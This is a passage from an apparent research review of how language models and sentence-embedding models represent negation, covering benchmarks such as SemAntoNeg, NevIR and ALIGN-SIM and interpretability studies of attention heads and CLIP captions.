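In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested five models on a much larger set of fill-in questions, to which they added words like "not" by hand. BERT's larger version completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave it a slightly higher probability after "cannot". In most of the question sets, the models ranked the candidate words in nearly the same order with and without the negation, with rank correlations above 0.85. They also changed the subject of a question, for example from Einstein's birthplace to Newton's. In most sets this altered the ranking more than negation did, so the predictions depended more on the topic than on whether the sentence was affirmative or negative.

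Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, objected that isolated sentences are a poor test. "Birds cannot fly" is a sensible remark about an ostrich, so "fly" is not clearly a wrong way to complete "Birds cannot ___". They wrote short contexts that rule out one answer. In one, Jessica, a printer, "doesn't like to draw", and the model has to complete "However, she does like to ___". To make the mistake more likely, they chose the excluded verb from the model's guesses about what Jessica likes to do.

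Their best model was a version of RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with extra training on filtered Wikipedia sentences. It repeated the excluded verb in about 8% of cases, compared with about 52% when the first sentence was affirmative and repeating the verb made sense. All but two of the models they tested were sensitive to negation, but they could still repeat an excluded verb that ranked high in their predictions. After the same extra training, BERT-large repeated the excluded verb in almost 40% of cases when that verb was its top prediction, and in only about 2% when it ranked fiftieth or lower.

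Ettinger had already seen a similar effect with more natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", where BERT-large favoured the true completion in every negative case. The set had only 16 sentences, and Ettinger attributed the improvement to how often such statements occur in the training text. The early results therefore show that expectations based on the topic can easily outweigh "not", but they do not show that masked models ignore it altogether. They also concern the prediction of a single word, whereas a similarity score compares whole sentences.

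### The SemAntoNeg test

Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022), in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*, tested similarity scores with their benchmark, SemAntoNeg. Each of its 3,152 items has an input sentence and three candidates, only one of which means the same as the input. A model passes an item if the correct candidate has the highest cosine similarity to the input. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

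To make the items, they took sentences with "not" and an adjective from a corpus of subtitles and looked up an antonym for each adjective. Adding or removing "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, and so does swapping the adjective, so doing both restores it. "I'm not guilty" should therefore match "I'm innocent". If the input is "I'm guilty", the candidates are:

| Candidate | Change | Lexical overlap with "I'm guilty" |
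|---|---|---|
| I'm not guilty | "not" added | 2/3 |
| I'm innocent | antonym | 1/3 |
| I'm not innocent (correct) | both | 1/4 |

In SemAntoNeg, the correct answer shares the fewest words with the input, even when the input already contains "not". A system that only counted shared words would score 0%, far below guessing, so a score near zero suggests that a model relies on shared wording.

Vahtola and colleagues tested 114 publicly available sentence-embedding models, which scored from 0.0% to 93.6%. Scores differed greatly depending on what developers had trained each model to do.

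| Training | Range of scores (%) |
|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 66.6 to 93.6 |
| Human similarity ratings | 58.7 to 83.3 |
| Paraphrase detection | 0.0 to 79.9 |
| General-purpose embedding | 1.9 to 81.2 |
| Web search (the MS MARCO dataset) | 0.0 to 4.3 |

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The training data therefore include sentences paired with their contradictions, which may be why models trained on this task did best. The most downloaded model at the time, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, scored 1.9%. An error analysis confirmed that the paraphrase models that scored below chance mostly chose the candidate with the highest lexical overlap, in which only "not" had changed.

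High scores on SemAntoNeg are less informative than low ones. Every item uses the pattern "not" plus an adjective, "good" appears in more than 270 inputs, and Vahtola and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule could solve the task. A model that does well on it is also not necessarily good at paraphrase in general. A version of BERT-large trained on inference scored 87.4% on SemAntoNeg but 75.9% on a standard paraphrase test, where the best specialised models exceed 90%.

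### Encoders built from language models

Most of the models in SemAntoNeg were small and trained to produce embeddings. In *ALIGN-SIM*, Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues (2024) compared five older encoders with eight that they built from large language models such as LLaMA, Mistral and OLMo. They tested all 13 on five criteria. Each involves a change to a sentence that should have a predictable effect on its similarity to the original.

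| Criterion | Expected result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic distinction | A paraphrase scores well above an unrelated sentence | Older encoders met this for about 72% of pairs, the others for about 61% |
| Synonym replacement | Similarity stays high | Three older encoders did best |
| Antonym replacement | A paraphrase scores above a version with one antonym | Nearly all failed, and LLaMA-2 partly succeeded |
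| Negation reworded as an affirmative | Similarity stays high | The best older encoder scored 0.757, the best of the others 0.491 |
| Jumbled words | A paraphrase scores above a scrambled version | Older encoders mostly failed, and several of the others did better |

No encoder met all five criteria. The antonym criterion is the most relevant to this view. The older encoders usually gave the sentence with the antonym a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, by up to 0.3, and the encoders built from language models did little better. All 13 encoders still averaged between 72% and 90% on SentEval, a popular set of classification tasks, so a developer relying on that benchmark would not have noticed the problem.

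A model could meet the fourth criterion while ignoring negation altogether, because the criterion compares a negated sentence with an affirmative sentence of the same meaning, and both are about the same topic. The researchers also multiplied each similarity by one minus the model's average similarity for unrelated pairs. If a model gives unrelated sentences 0.8 on average, a similarity of 0.95 becomes 0.19. The adjustment corrects for models that give high cosines to almost everything, but it does not show whether a model can tell an affirmation from a denial.

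A later study by an overlapping team, *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025), measured the effect of negation itself. The team used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write sentences based on a set of 1,200 words and to vary them in nine ways, including synonyms, negation, questions, the passive voice, paraphrase and the use of a word in a different sense. They reported the angle between sentence vectors in degrees, where 22 degrees corresponds to a cosine of about 0.93.

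| Model | Synonym | Negation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 18.1 | 38.5 | 42.6 |
| SimCSE | 9.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| LLaMA-2 | 12.9 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| LLaMA-3 | 12.4 | 21.8 | 27.2 |
| Mistral | 11.2 | 19.7 | 25.9 |
| OLMo | 13.8 | 24.5 | 31.2 |
| OpenELM | 8.6 | 13.0 | 20.1 |

In six of the seven models, negating a sentence moved its vector less than paraphrasing it did, and in SimCSE the two were almost equal. In the LLaMA, Mistral and OLMo models, even rewriting a sentence in the passive voice moved its vector further than negating it did. The researchers suggest that a sentence and its negation shared so many words that the one that differed had little effect on the vector.

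The synonym column complicates that explanation. Negation moved the vectors one and a half to three times as far as replacing a word with a synonym did, but it should have moved them less if they tracked only shared words. In a ten-word sentence with no repeated words, replacing one word leaves a lexical overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, while inserting "not" leaves 10/11, or 0.91. The scores follow wording closely, but they are also more sensitive to "not" than to an ordinary word.

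### Newer embedding models

Developers now mostly use embedding models released after SemAntoNeg. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested several widely used families, including GTE, BGE and E5. In one example, human raters compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" and gave them a similarity of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight of the nine models in this example gave a simple negation of the headline a higher score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally.

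Cao then used a large set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings and a tool that negates sentences automatically. For each pair, Cao checked whether the models placed the first sentence closer to the second or to its own negation. The negation was closer 99.27% of the time for pairs that raters judged almost unrelated (0 to 0.2), and 51.57% of the time for pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8. The models in effect treated a sentence and its negation like a pair rated about 0.6, which the rating scale describes as roughly equivalent but with some important information changed.

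For the closest paraphrases, rated 0.8 to 1, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation in 77.25% of cases. This is evidence against the strongest form of the view, under which the negation should nearly always score higher, though more than a fifth of good paraphrases still did not outscore the negation. Cao did not match the pairs for shared words, so some paraphrases may have scored higher because they repeated much of the original.

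Frias's more recent audit included versions of BGE, E5, GTE and two other model families. Frias compared reversals, which shared about 72% of their words with the original, with faithful restatements, which shared about 6%. In all 180 comparisons, the restatement moved the vector farther than the reversal did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. This difference disappears or changes direction when both kinds of rewrite share equally many words, as discussed in the section on shared words.

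The deployed drift guard in the same audit accepted all 56 rewrites that broke the meaning of an instruction. The scores were most misleading when a rewrite weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity, and less so for negation. This is what the view predicts, since any small edit that keeps the topic and most of the words should barely change the score. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026), a test that also bears on unseen text, TF-IDF did better than expected compared with neural embeddings. TF-IDF only counts words and gives rare ones more weight.

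Document search shows more progress. Search systems either compare separate vectors for the query and document (bi-encoders) or read the two together (cross-encoders). In *NevIR* (2023), a search benchmark built around negation, bi-encoders did worse than random ranking and cross-encoders only slightly better. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) confirmed that most ranking models performed at or below random, but found that GritLM, a newer bi-encoder built on a large language model, did about as well as many cross-encoders. The best systems were language models that rank a whole list of documents at once, but they still fell short of human performance.

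For embedding models in current use, Cao and Frias's results replace SemAntoNeg's scores for older general-purpose models such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2. GritLM's result replaces the earlier finding that bi-encoders rank worse than chance on negation. SemAntoNeg is still useful for judging the effects of training, because it includes many versions of the same networks trained differently.

### Captions for sounds

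In *The Sound of Absence*, Kuan and Lee (2026) examined models that place sound recordings and written captions in a single vector space, which lets users search for a sound by describing it. They also studied the text vectors separately. In each of 1,000 controlled items, they compared a caption of the form "P, with no Y" with "P, with Y", where P is the sounds that are present and Y is another sound.

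Because even unrelated captions can score highly in these models, Kuan and Lee rescaled the cosines:

affinity = (s_affirmative − s_unrelated) / (s_paraphrase − s_unrelated)

Each s is the similarity between the negated caption and another caption. An affinity of 0 means that the affirmative caption, which contradicts the negated one, is only as similar to it as an unrelated caption is, and 1 means that it is as similar as a paraphrase. The average affinity over five versions of a model called CLAP was 1.07, so the affirmative caption was slightly closer than the paraphrase. For example, if an unrelated caption scored 0.50 and a paraphrase 0.90, the affirmative caption would score about 0.93.

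Changing "with" to "with no" in a caption moved its text vector only 30% as far as replacing one of the sounds with a different sound. Deleting the grammatical and negative words, leaving only a list of sounds, gave a vector with a similarity of 0.82 to that of the full caption. The text vectors mainly recorded which sounds a caption mentioned.

This affected search as well. Kuan and Lee made pairs of recordings that were identical except that one contained Y and the other a substitute sound. They measured each recording's similarity to a caption and subtracted the second score from the first. A negated caption should give a negative difference, but the average was +0.018, compared with +0.072 for the affirmative caption. The "no Y" caption was therefore still more similar to the recording with Y, though by only a quarter as much. On multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was a negated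 caption, all eight models, including one built on a large language model, scored between 0.2% and 7.1%, where guessing would score 25%.

Kuan and Lee conclude that these models fail to encode negated concepts, whereas *Similarity Is Not Logic* found that image-caption models register "not" but that the similarity score fails to use it. The wording may explain some of the disagreement, because Kuan and Lee used "no", and in the image study "no X" carried the weakest negation signal (0.53) and "not a X" the strongest (0.65). Models trained on captions are also an extreme case, because captions usually describe what is present. The result shows how weak negation can become under such training, but it is less informative about embedding models trained on varied text.

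### Why training could produce these scores

Text generators and masked models learn from the contexts in which words appear, and a claim and its denial share much the same contexts. People use the same words about traffic, repairs and closures whether they say a bridge is open or not open. Predicting those words depends heavily on the topic and much less on whether the bridge is open. Antonyms such as "open" and "closed" have similar representations for the same reason.

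Negation also gives little information about the next word. A few words are likely after "A robin is a", but almost any noun can truthfully follow "A robin is not a". Ettinger argues that a model trained only to predict will use the most reliable cues, so it may never learn what "not" implies. Kassner and Schütze add that negated sentences are rarer in training text, so the most similar sentence a model has seen will often be affirmative.

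Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, though. Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences about 200 subjects. The model memorised the training sentences with 90% accuracy, but scored only 20% on unseen sentences that followed from them, such as "x is not bad" after "x is good". The score was equally low for affirmative sentences, so the model had failed to learn how the two forms are related, not only how to handle "not". After further training to label sentences as true or false, it scored 100%.

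Turning such a model into an embedding model can strengthen the effect of topic. Training for search pulls a question towards the passages that answer it, and "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is not open" both answer "Is the bridge open?" If training gives each statement a cosine of c with the question, geometry limits how different the statements can be:

cos(statement, denial) ≥ 2c² − 1

Two vectors that each lie within an angle θ of a third can be at most 2θ apart. If a statement and its denial each have a cosine of 0.9 with the same third text, their cosine with each other must therefore be at least 0.62. At 0.95, the minimum is about 0.8. This is desirable for search, since a user who asks a question wants to find either answer. It becomes a fault when a duplicate filter or drift guard uses the same score to decide whether two texts agree.

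Similarity ratings and benchmarks do little to correct this. Cao points out that the standard rating scale mainly measures topic. Two texts that are not equivalent but share some details receive 0.4, and the scale has no rule for rating a denial. Most of the tasks in MTEB, the main benchmark for embedding models, involve search, classification or clustering, so a model can rank highly without distinguishing a claim from its negation.

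SemAntoNeg allows a rough test of this explanation because it includes several versions of DistilBERT, a small network derived from BERT. Each version's name indicates its training data.

| Training of DistilBERT | SemAntoNeg score (%) |
|---|---|
| Inference | 81.2 |
| Inference, then similarity ratings | 76.5 |
| Inference, similarity ratings, then duplicate questions | 67.2 |
| Web search, English versions | 0.0 to 0.7 |

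Each further stage of training on similarity lowered the score, and training for search reduced it to nearly zero. BERT and RoBERTa models already trained on inference also scored 4 to 11 points lower after training on similarity ratings. The versions may differ in other ways, such as the amount of training data. But the DistilBERT versions all share the same basic network, so its size and design cannot explain a gap of about 80 points.

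## The view that attention computes negation but the answer loses it

The scores in the previous section suggest that "not" barely changes what a model represents. On the third view, those scores are accurate, but attention in the middle layers still works out what a negated phrase means. Then either later layers push the model toward another answer, or a similarity score doesn't capture the part of the vector that holds the result.

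Zhou and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view. Their central example is the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". "Dog" is a correct completion, but "frog" is more strongly associated with "amphibian".

### Ablation and patching

Linear probes cannot show whether a model uses the information they find. Ablation and patching test this by changing the computation while the model runs.

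The simplest way to switch off, or ablate, a component is to set its output to zero. But the rest of the network may never receive a zero in normal operation, so a changed answer might only reflect the unusual input. Zhou and colleagues used a gentler method called attention sink, which lets a token attend only to itself and to the first token, a marker for the start of the text that carries no information about the sentence. This mainly stops the head from bringing in information from other words. It should disturb the model fairly little, because inactive attention heads tend to attend to the marker anyway, and the last token in the study's prompts already gave 64% to 80% of its attention to these two positions.

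To patch a component, the researchers run the model on "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and record the component's output. They then run the model on the negated prompt, replacing the component's output with the recorded one. If the model's answer switches from "dog" to "frog", the component's output probably mattered for processing "not".

The recorded output comes from a prompt about amphibians, so the switch could also happen because that output actively promotes "frog". Ablation avoids this problem because it removes information without adding any from another prompt. Zhou and colleagues therefore used both methods and looked for layers where the results agreed.

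### Sensitivity and accuracy

Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 questions by hand and used GPT-4 to extend them to 162, on subjects such as animals, materials, cities and software. They phrased each question four ways, giving 648 negated prompts, each with an affirmative version. They tested six models with roughly 7 billion parameters each, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

Each prompt has one correct and one incorrect candidate answer. A model is correct on a prompt if it gives the right candidate the higher logit, which is the raw score for a possible next token before the model converts scores to probabilities. Guessing would therefore succeed half the time. The six models were correct on 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts but on only 45% to 58% of the negated ones.

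The researchers also measured whether "not" moved the scores in the right direction. Let Δ be the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog". A model is sensitive to negation on this item if

Δ(negated prompt) > Δ(affirmative prompt)

Suppose "frog" scores 18 and "dog" 12 on the affirmative prompt, so Δ, the "dog" score minus the "frog" score, is −6. On the negated prompt, "frog" falls to 15 and "dog" rises to 14, so Δ is −1. The model counts as sensitive because Δ increased, but it still answers "frog". Sensitivity was between 95% and 98% in all six models. When the researchers chose pairs of answer tokens at random, 500 times per model, the average shift in Δ was almost never as large.

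In these results, the models nearly always respond to "not" in the right direction, but often too weakly to change the answer. This sensitivity doesn't show that a model has computed the meaning of "not an amphibian", because a model would also be sensitive if it slightly lowered the score of every word associated with "amphibian" whenever "not" came before "amphibian".

### Following "not" through the network

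To see how the models process the phrase, Zhou and colleagues looked inside two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The account below follows Llama.

In the early layers, attention carries "not" to the position of "amphibian". The researchers collected the hidden states at that position from the affirmative and negated prompts. They took the two directions along which the states varied most and, in the plane these span, found the direction that best separated the two kinds of prompt. On held-out prompts, this direction distinguished affirmative from negated almost perfectly by layer 4.

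The method starts from the directions in which hidden states vary most, so negation must account for much of the variation at this position. Polarity was only a small coordinate in the toy example of the bridge, but the vectors there represented whole sentences, while these hidden states belong to the single word that "not" applies to.

However, the result at layer 4 shows only that the model has moved the word "not" to the right place, but the model need not have combined it with "amphibian". The affirmative prompts contain "indeed" where the negated ones contain "not", so the classifier only has to tell which of the two words came shortly before. A head that copies nearby words forward would be enough for this.

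The combined meaning reaches the last token, where the model predicts the next word, around layer 14. When the researchers applied attention sink at the last token to a few neighbouring layers at a time, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply around this layer. They identified the same region with patching, and both methods also showed that middle layers were important in Mistral-7B. In these tests, they averaged the logits of several right and wrong answers for each prompt so that the result would not depend on one particular word.

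To see what attention delivers there, they used the logit lens, which takes a vector from inside the network and applies the final step that normally turns the last hidden state into scores for words. The highest-scoring words show which answers the vector promotes. Attention promoted "solid" for "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for a place not located near the ocean. None of these words appears in the prompt, so attention was not just passing along "not" and the negated word separately.

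Finally, the multi-layer perceptrons in roughly layers 17 to 25 turn this general idea into specific answers. The researchers split the perceptrons' outputs with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a vector as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. After attention had promoted "solid" in the prompt about gases, one direction in layer 22 promoted "metal" and "silver". In a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, a direction in layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

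This last step has the weakest support. The researchers inspected about 20 prompts by hand, with about 50 directions for each, and found directions that clearly promoted suitable answers for only eight prompts. For the others, they either could not interpret the directions or found that the autoencoder's error accounted for the effect.

### Construction and suppression

A model could handle "not an amphibian" in two ways. With suppression, it raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. With construction, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that itself raises the scores of mammals or birds. The difference matters for sentence vectors because construction could give "not a gas" a vector close to that of "solid", which is what a measure of meaning needs. If the model only suppresses, the vector may still mostly represent gases, with a signal that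 lowers the scores of certain words when the model answers.

Zhou and colleagues looked for both mechanisms in the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18. They took the ten words that each output promoted most and asked another language model, gpt-oss-120b, whether any of them expressed the negated idea. In more than 80% of examples, at least one layer promoted such a word. They did the same for the lowest-scoring words and found words related to the negated concept itself in more than 30% of examples. Both counts peaked at layer 14. The researchers conclude that the models use both mechanisms and that construction contributes more.

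The 80% figure probably overstates how often construction happens. Each example has 90 chances to match, from ten words at each of nine layers, and one match is enough. The instructions for gpt-oss-120b were to leave out ambiguous words, but in one of their examples "remaining" counts as possible evidence of "not biodegradable". Counting matches for the affirmative prompts in the same way would show how many arise by chance.

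The two percentages also aren't directly comparable. Far more words fit "not in Europe" than "in Europe", so a random list of words is more likely to contain a match for construction. Suppression may also lower the scores of the right words without putting them among the ten lowest in the whole vocabulary. The examples of "solid" and "inland" are good evidence that construction occurs, but the gap between 80% and 30% is weak evidence of how important it is relative to suppression.

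### Shortcut attention

If the middle layers have the right answer, something after them must cause the errors. In Llama, switching off attention around layer 17 improved accuracy on negated prompts. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to switching off "shortcut" heads, which promote words that often occur with "amphibian", such as "frog", whether or not the prompt contains "not".

They then switched off attention from a chosen layer through the last. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model answered correctly with its best starting layer.

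| Model | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, late attention off | Layers switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 17 to 32 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 65.9 | 18 to 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 68.7 | 21 to 32 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 66.1 | 27 to 42 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 23 to 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 28 to 36 |

All six models improved, and accuracy on the affirmative prompts stayed close to its normal level. Removing information from a network usually makes it worse, so this improvement is strong evidence that late attention works against the negation. Skipping the late layers, by applying the logit lens to an earlier hidden state, raised accuracy less, to between 54% and 62%. This fits the account in which late perceptrons turn the negated idea into specific answers, since skipping whole layers removes those perceptrons too.

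The training history of OLMo-2, whose developers published intermediate versions, also fits this view. The model was sensitive to negation from an early stage, but its accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in training, then recovered and levelled off. One would expect an early fall if a model quickly learns which words go together and only later learns when to disregard those associations.

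Late attention explains less than half of the problem, however. In Llama, switching it off reduced the 45-percentage-point gap between affirmative and negated accuracy by about 17 points. Across the six models, it closed about a fifth to two fifths of the gap. Roughly a third of the negated answers were still wrong, compared with half for guessing.

The reported gains may also be somewhat too large, because the researchers tried every possible starting layer and reported each model's best result on the same prompts they used to choose the layer. Choosing the layer on half of the questions and testing it on the other half would give a fairer estimate. The test set is small, since its 648 prompts are rewordings of only 162 questions. Accuracy also depended somewhat on the choice of answers. Using several answers per prompt instead of one raised accuracy on negated prompts from 55.7% to 64.0%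 in Qwen3, and by smaller amounts in the other models.

All the prompts have an explicit cue such as "not" or "cannot", so the study doesn't cover "unhappy", "seldom" or "nobody". It also measures next-word choice and never compares sentence vectors, so its main implication for similarity is indirect. If shortcuts grow stronger in the late layers, a sentence vector from the middle of the network might represent negation better than one from the end.

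### A correction that is too weak

More recently, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found much the same route through the network but a different reason for the errors. They tested instruction-tuned models, mainly Google's Gemma 3-12B, which has 48 layers. They took questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" from six existing datasets and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". The models often gave the same answer, "Madrid", to the negated question.

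The researchers patched one route at a time and measured how far each patch moved the model's preference back toward the original answer. A patch that scored 100% would completely undo the effect of negation.

| Route that was patched | Layers with the largest effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From "not" directly to the last token | Not applicable | 1.3% |
| From "not" to the words that name the kind of answer ("the capital of") | 8 to 11 | 15.1% |
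| From those words to the last token | 22 to 25 | 21.9% |

The negation therefore reaches the last token mostly through other words, as Zhou and colleagues also found. At the last token, it shifts the hidden state in a similar direction whatever the question is about. At layer 22, the shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with their mean. Subtracting the mean shift at layer 25 restored the model's original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, so the shift was affecting its answers.

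The location varies between models. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting the shift at layer 24 had no effect, and the effect was largest at layer 13, close to layer 14, which Zhou and colleagues identified in the base version. In Qwen3.5-9B, even subtracting it at an earlier layer had only a small effect. A single direction at the last token therefore describes negation well in the Gemma models but poorly in Qwen3.5.

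Yoon and colleagues found three changes after the signal arrives. Some attention heads retrieve less information about the original answer. Others retrieve more about the kind of answer that the question needs, such as a city. Neurons in the perceptrons then promote particular candidates of that kind, such as "Paris", and tend to promote the same ones whichever answer the model has to exclude.

This is a weaker form of construction than the one Zhou and colleagues describe. A true representation of "not the capital of Spain" would never promote "Madrid", but a model that habitually answers "Paris" to negated questions will be wrong when asked for a city that is not the capital of France. The researchers found this pattern in their behavioural tests, where models changed their answer less often if the original answer was also their most common reply to negated questions. This held in 42 of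 44 combinations of model and dataset.

Suppressing the original answer also appears to matter more here than promoting the alternative. Doubling the change that negation causes in 256 selected neurons made the original answer about 3,900 times less likely (a drop of 8.26 in log-probability) and the alternative about three times less likely (a drop of 1.06). The alternative therefore gained on the original only because the original fell further.

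The tasks may explain some of the difference. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the prompt includes the category to avoid, so the model can combine "not" with that word. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the model has to recall "Madrid" to avoid it. The second task is closer to how people use negation in questions about facts.

To find the cause of errors, Yoon and colleagues compared questions where the model changed its answer with questions where it repeated it. One head in layer 31 normally attends to words that point to the answer, such as "Spain". Negation cut the share of the head's attention on these words from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated it. Doubling the neurons' response in the failed cases reduced the rate of repeated answers from 100% to 58.6%.

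They conclude that the errors arise partly because the correction can be too weak to overcome strong support for the original answer. If so, "computed but lost" is only partly right, because the model computed less of the negation in the failed cases. Yet more than half of the repeated answers remained even when the response was doubled, so a competing shortcut may also contribute.

Both studies can explain why models repeat the original answer more often when they are confident in it. A strong association between "Spain" and "Madrid" would reinforce a shortcut and be harder for a fixed correction to overcome. Switching off late attention and strengthening the correction on the same failed prompts would show how many errors come from the shortcut and how many from a weak correction. So far, the two results come from different models and tasks.

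### The heads in GPT-2

In a smaller study, *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) claim to have found the heads responsible for negation in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. They created 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates, on topics such as capital cities, abilities and likes, and patched one head at a time. The largest effects came from a few heads in layers 4 to 6, especially head 11 in layer 5 and head 4 in layer 4.

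The location roughly fits the other two studies, since all three point to the middle of the network. But the interpretation depends on a score whose sign seems to be the wrong way round. The Negation Effect Score is

NES = log P(t | a) − log P(t | n)

where t is a target word, a is the affirmative beginning of a sentence and n is the negated one. The target is the same in both. Suppose that "Paris" has a probability of 0.60 after "The capital of France is" and 0.08 after "The capital of France is not". The score is log(0.60/0.08), or about 2. The model has made a false completion much less likely, which is the correct response. Al Mofael and colleagues, however, count every positive score as a failure and every negative one as a success.

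Their sentences about capital cities had an average score of 2.04 and a "failure" rate of 100%. If the target is the word that makes the affirmative sentence true, negation lowered its probability in every pair, by a factor of nearly eight on average. This looks like sensitivity to negation, but it is not strong evidence of understanding, because almost any single word is unlikely after "is not". Comparing two candidate answers, as Zhou and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

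The sign also changes what the ablation means. When the researchers set the outputs of the most influential heads to zero in the negated sentences, the score rose. The probability after the affirmative beginning stayed the same, so the target must have become even less likely after the negated one. The heads had been supporting the target despite the negation, which would make them more like shortcut heads than heads that carry out negation. Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that the heads may favour affirmative statements, and that removing them might help the model respect "not". But this explanation conflicts with their convention, under which the same rise means that the model has become less sensitive to negation.

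A second experiment, which the researchers call a "rescue", adds to the difficulty. After an ablation, a rescue normally restores what was removed to see whether the original behaviour returns. Here, they inserted the outputs that the heads had produced on the affirmative sentences, and the score rose further above its baseline instead of returning to it. They explain that the inserted outputs carried evidence for the affirmative reading. Under the formula, though, such evidence should have made the target more likely in the negated sentence and so moved the score toward zero. The experiment does show that these heads affect the prediction, since random heads had almost no effect, but it doesn't show that they carry a signal for affirmation or negation.

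The researchers also tested the same heads on xNot360, a public set of 360 sentence pairs, where the effect of ablation was reversed.

| Condition | Average score on xNot360 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.762 |
| Heads switched off | 0.755 |
| Affirmative outputs inserted | 0.764 |

Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that the heads may behave differently in natural text than in their templates, but xNot360 is not natural text either. *A negation detection assessment of GPTs* (Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the dataset, also started from sentence templates and negated parts of them. Only 180 of the 360 pairs contain sentences that negate each other. The other 180 are there to catch systems that react to the word "not" alone. For example, "Studying hard will result in good grades" is paired with "Not studying hard will result in good grades", and both can be true. Al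 Mofael and colleagues describe all 360 as affirmative and negated pairs, which would mix the two kinds in one average.

The reversal is also tiny, since a change of 0.007 in the score changes the target's relative probability by less than 1%. The safest conclusion from the study is that a few heads in the middle of GPT-2 Small influence which word follows a negation in the study's own templates. We can't tell from the results whether those heads help or hinder negation, and the results add little to the evidence from the larger models.

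### When the read-out is a similarity score

The studies so far concern models that choose the next word. Similarity scores use a model's representations differently, and they can lose information even when late attention isn't the cause. The clearest evidence comes from models such as CLIP, which turn photographs and captions into vectors in a shared space. *Similarity Is Not Logic*, described earlier, found that "not" shifts the caption vectors in a consistent direction. It also examined why the shift has so little effect on which photographs match a caption.

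They compared captions such as "a dog" and "no dog". Given "a dog", CLIP ranked photographs with dogs above those without at an AUROC of 0.88. The caption "no dog" should reverse this order, but CLIP ranked the photographs almost the same way for both captions, with a rank correlation of 0.94. When tested on whether it scored photographs without the object higher for "no X", CLIP reached an AUROC of only 0.112, far below chance.

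To explain this, the researchers split the vector t of a caption into two parts:

t = t_span + t_⊥

The first part is a combination of the vectors of the plain concepts, such as "a dog". The second is at right angles to the first and contains whatever the words "no", "and" or "or" add. A photograph's similarity to the whole vector is the sum of its similarities to the two parts.

A simplified example shows how the first part can dominate. Suppose the vector for "no dog" extends 10 units in the direction for dogs and 1 unit in a direction for absence. A photograph of a dog has coordinates (3, 0) in those directions, and a photograph without a dog has coordinates (1, 2). The first scores 10 × 3 = 30 and the second scores 10 + 2 = 12, so the photograph of the dog ranks higher. If the absence part were 15 times as long, the second photograph would score 10 + 30 = 40 and rank higher instead.

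When the researchers applied this kind of amplification to real captions, the AUROC for a single negated concept rose from 0.12 to about 0.66 as they lengthened the second part. About a third of the comparisons were still wrong, so the vector contains a real but weak signal for negation.

Handling negation outside the vector worked much better. The researchers computed the evidence p that a photograph contains the concept and used 1 − p as the score for its absence, which reached an AUROC of 0.887. A fuller version uses a language model to find the concepts and logical words in a caption, scores each concept separately and then adjusts the usual similarity score. On the researchers' own test of logical captions, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 58.3% to 85.5%, with almost no change in ordinary search. This is a practical fix, but it is only weak evidence of what the text encoder represents,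 because a separate program handles the "no" and CLIP only has to recognise the dog.

Captions that exclude two things are a harder case for the view. For "neither a cat nor a dog", photographs containing neither animal should score highest, but this pattern did not hold for any pair of concepts the researchers tested. Amplifying the second part of the vector did not help, because that part responded to whether the two things were prominent in the picture and so ranked photographs in the wrong order, with an AUROC of about 0.17. "Not a cat and not a dog" gave nearly the same result, so the unusual grammar of "neither" was not the cause. A read-out could correct the order by reversing the sign of this part, but it would first need the information that the caption was a denial, which it was supposed to get from the vector.

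## Whether shared words explain the results

Negating a sentence usually adds a word and keeps the rest, while paraphrasing it replaces most of the words. A negated sentence could therefore score as more similar to the original than a paraphrase does, either because the score doesn't depend on meaning or because it depends on meaning but more strongly on wording. Only a comparison between sentences that share equally many words with the original can distinguish these explanations.

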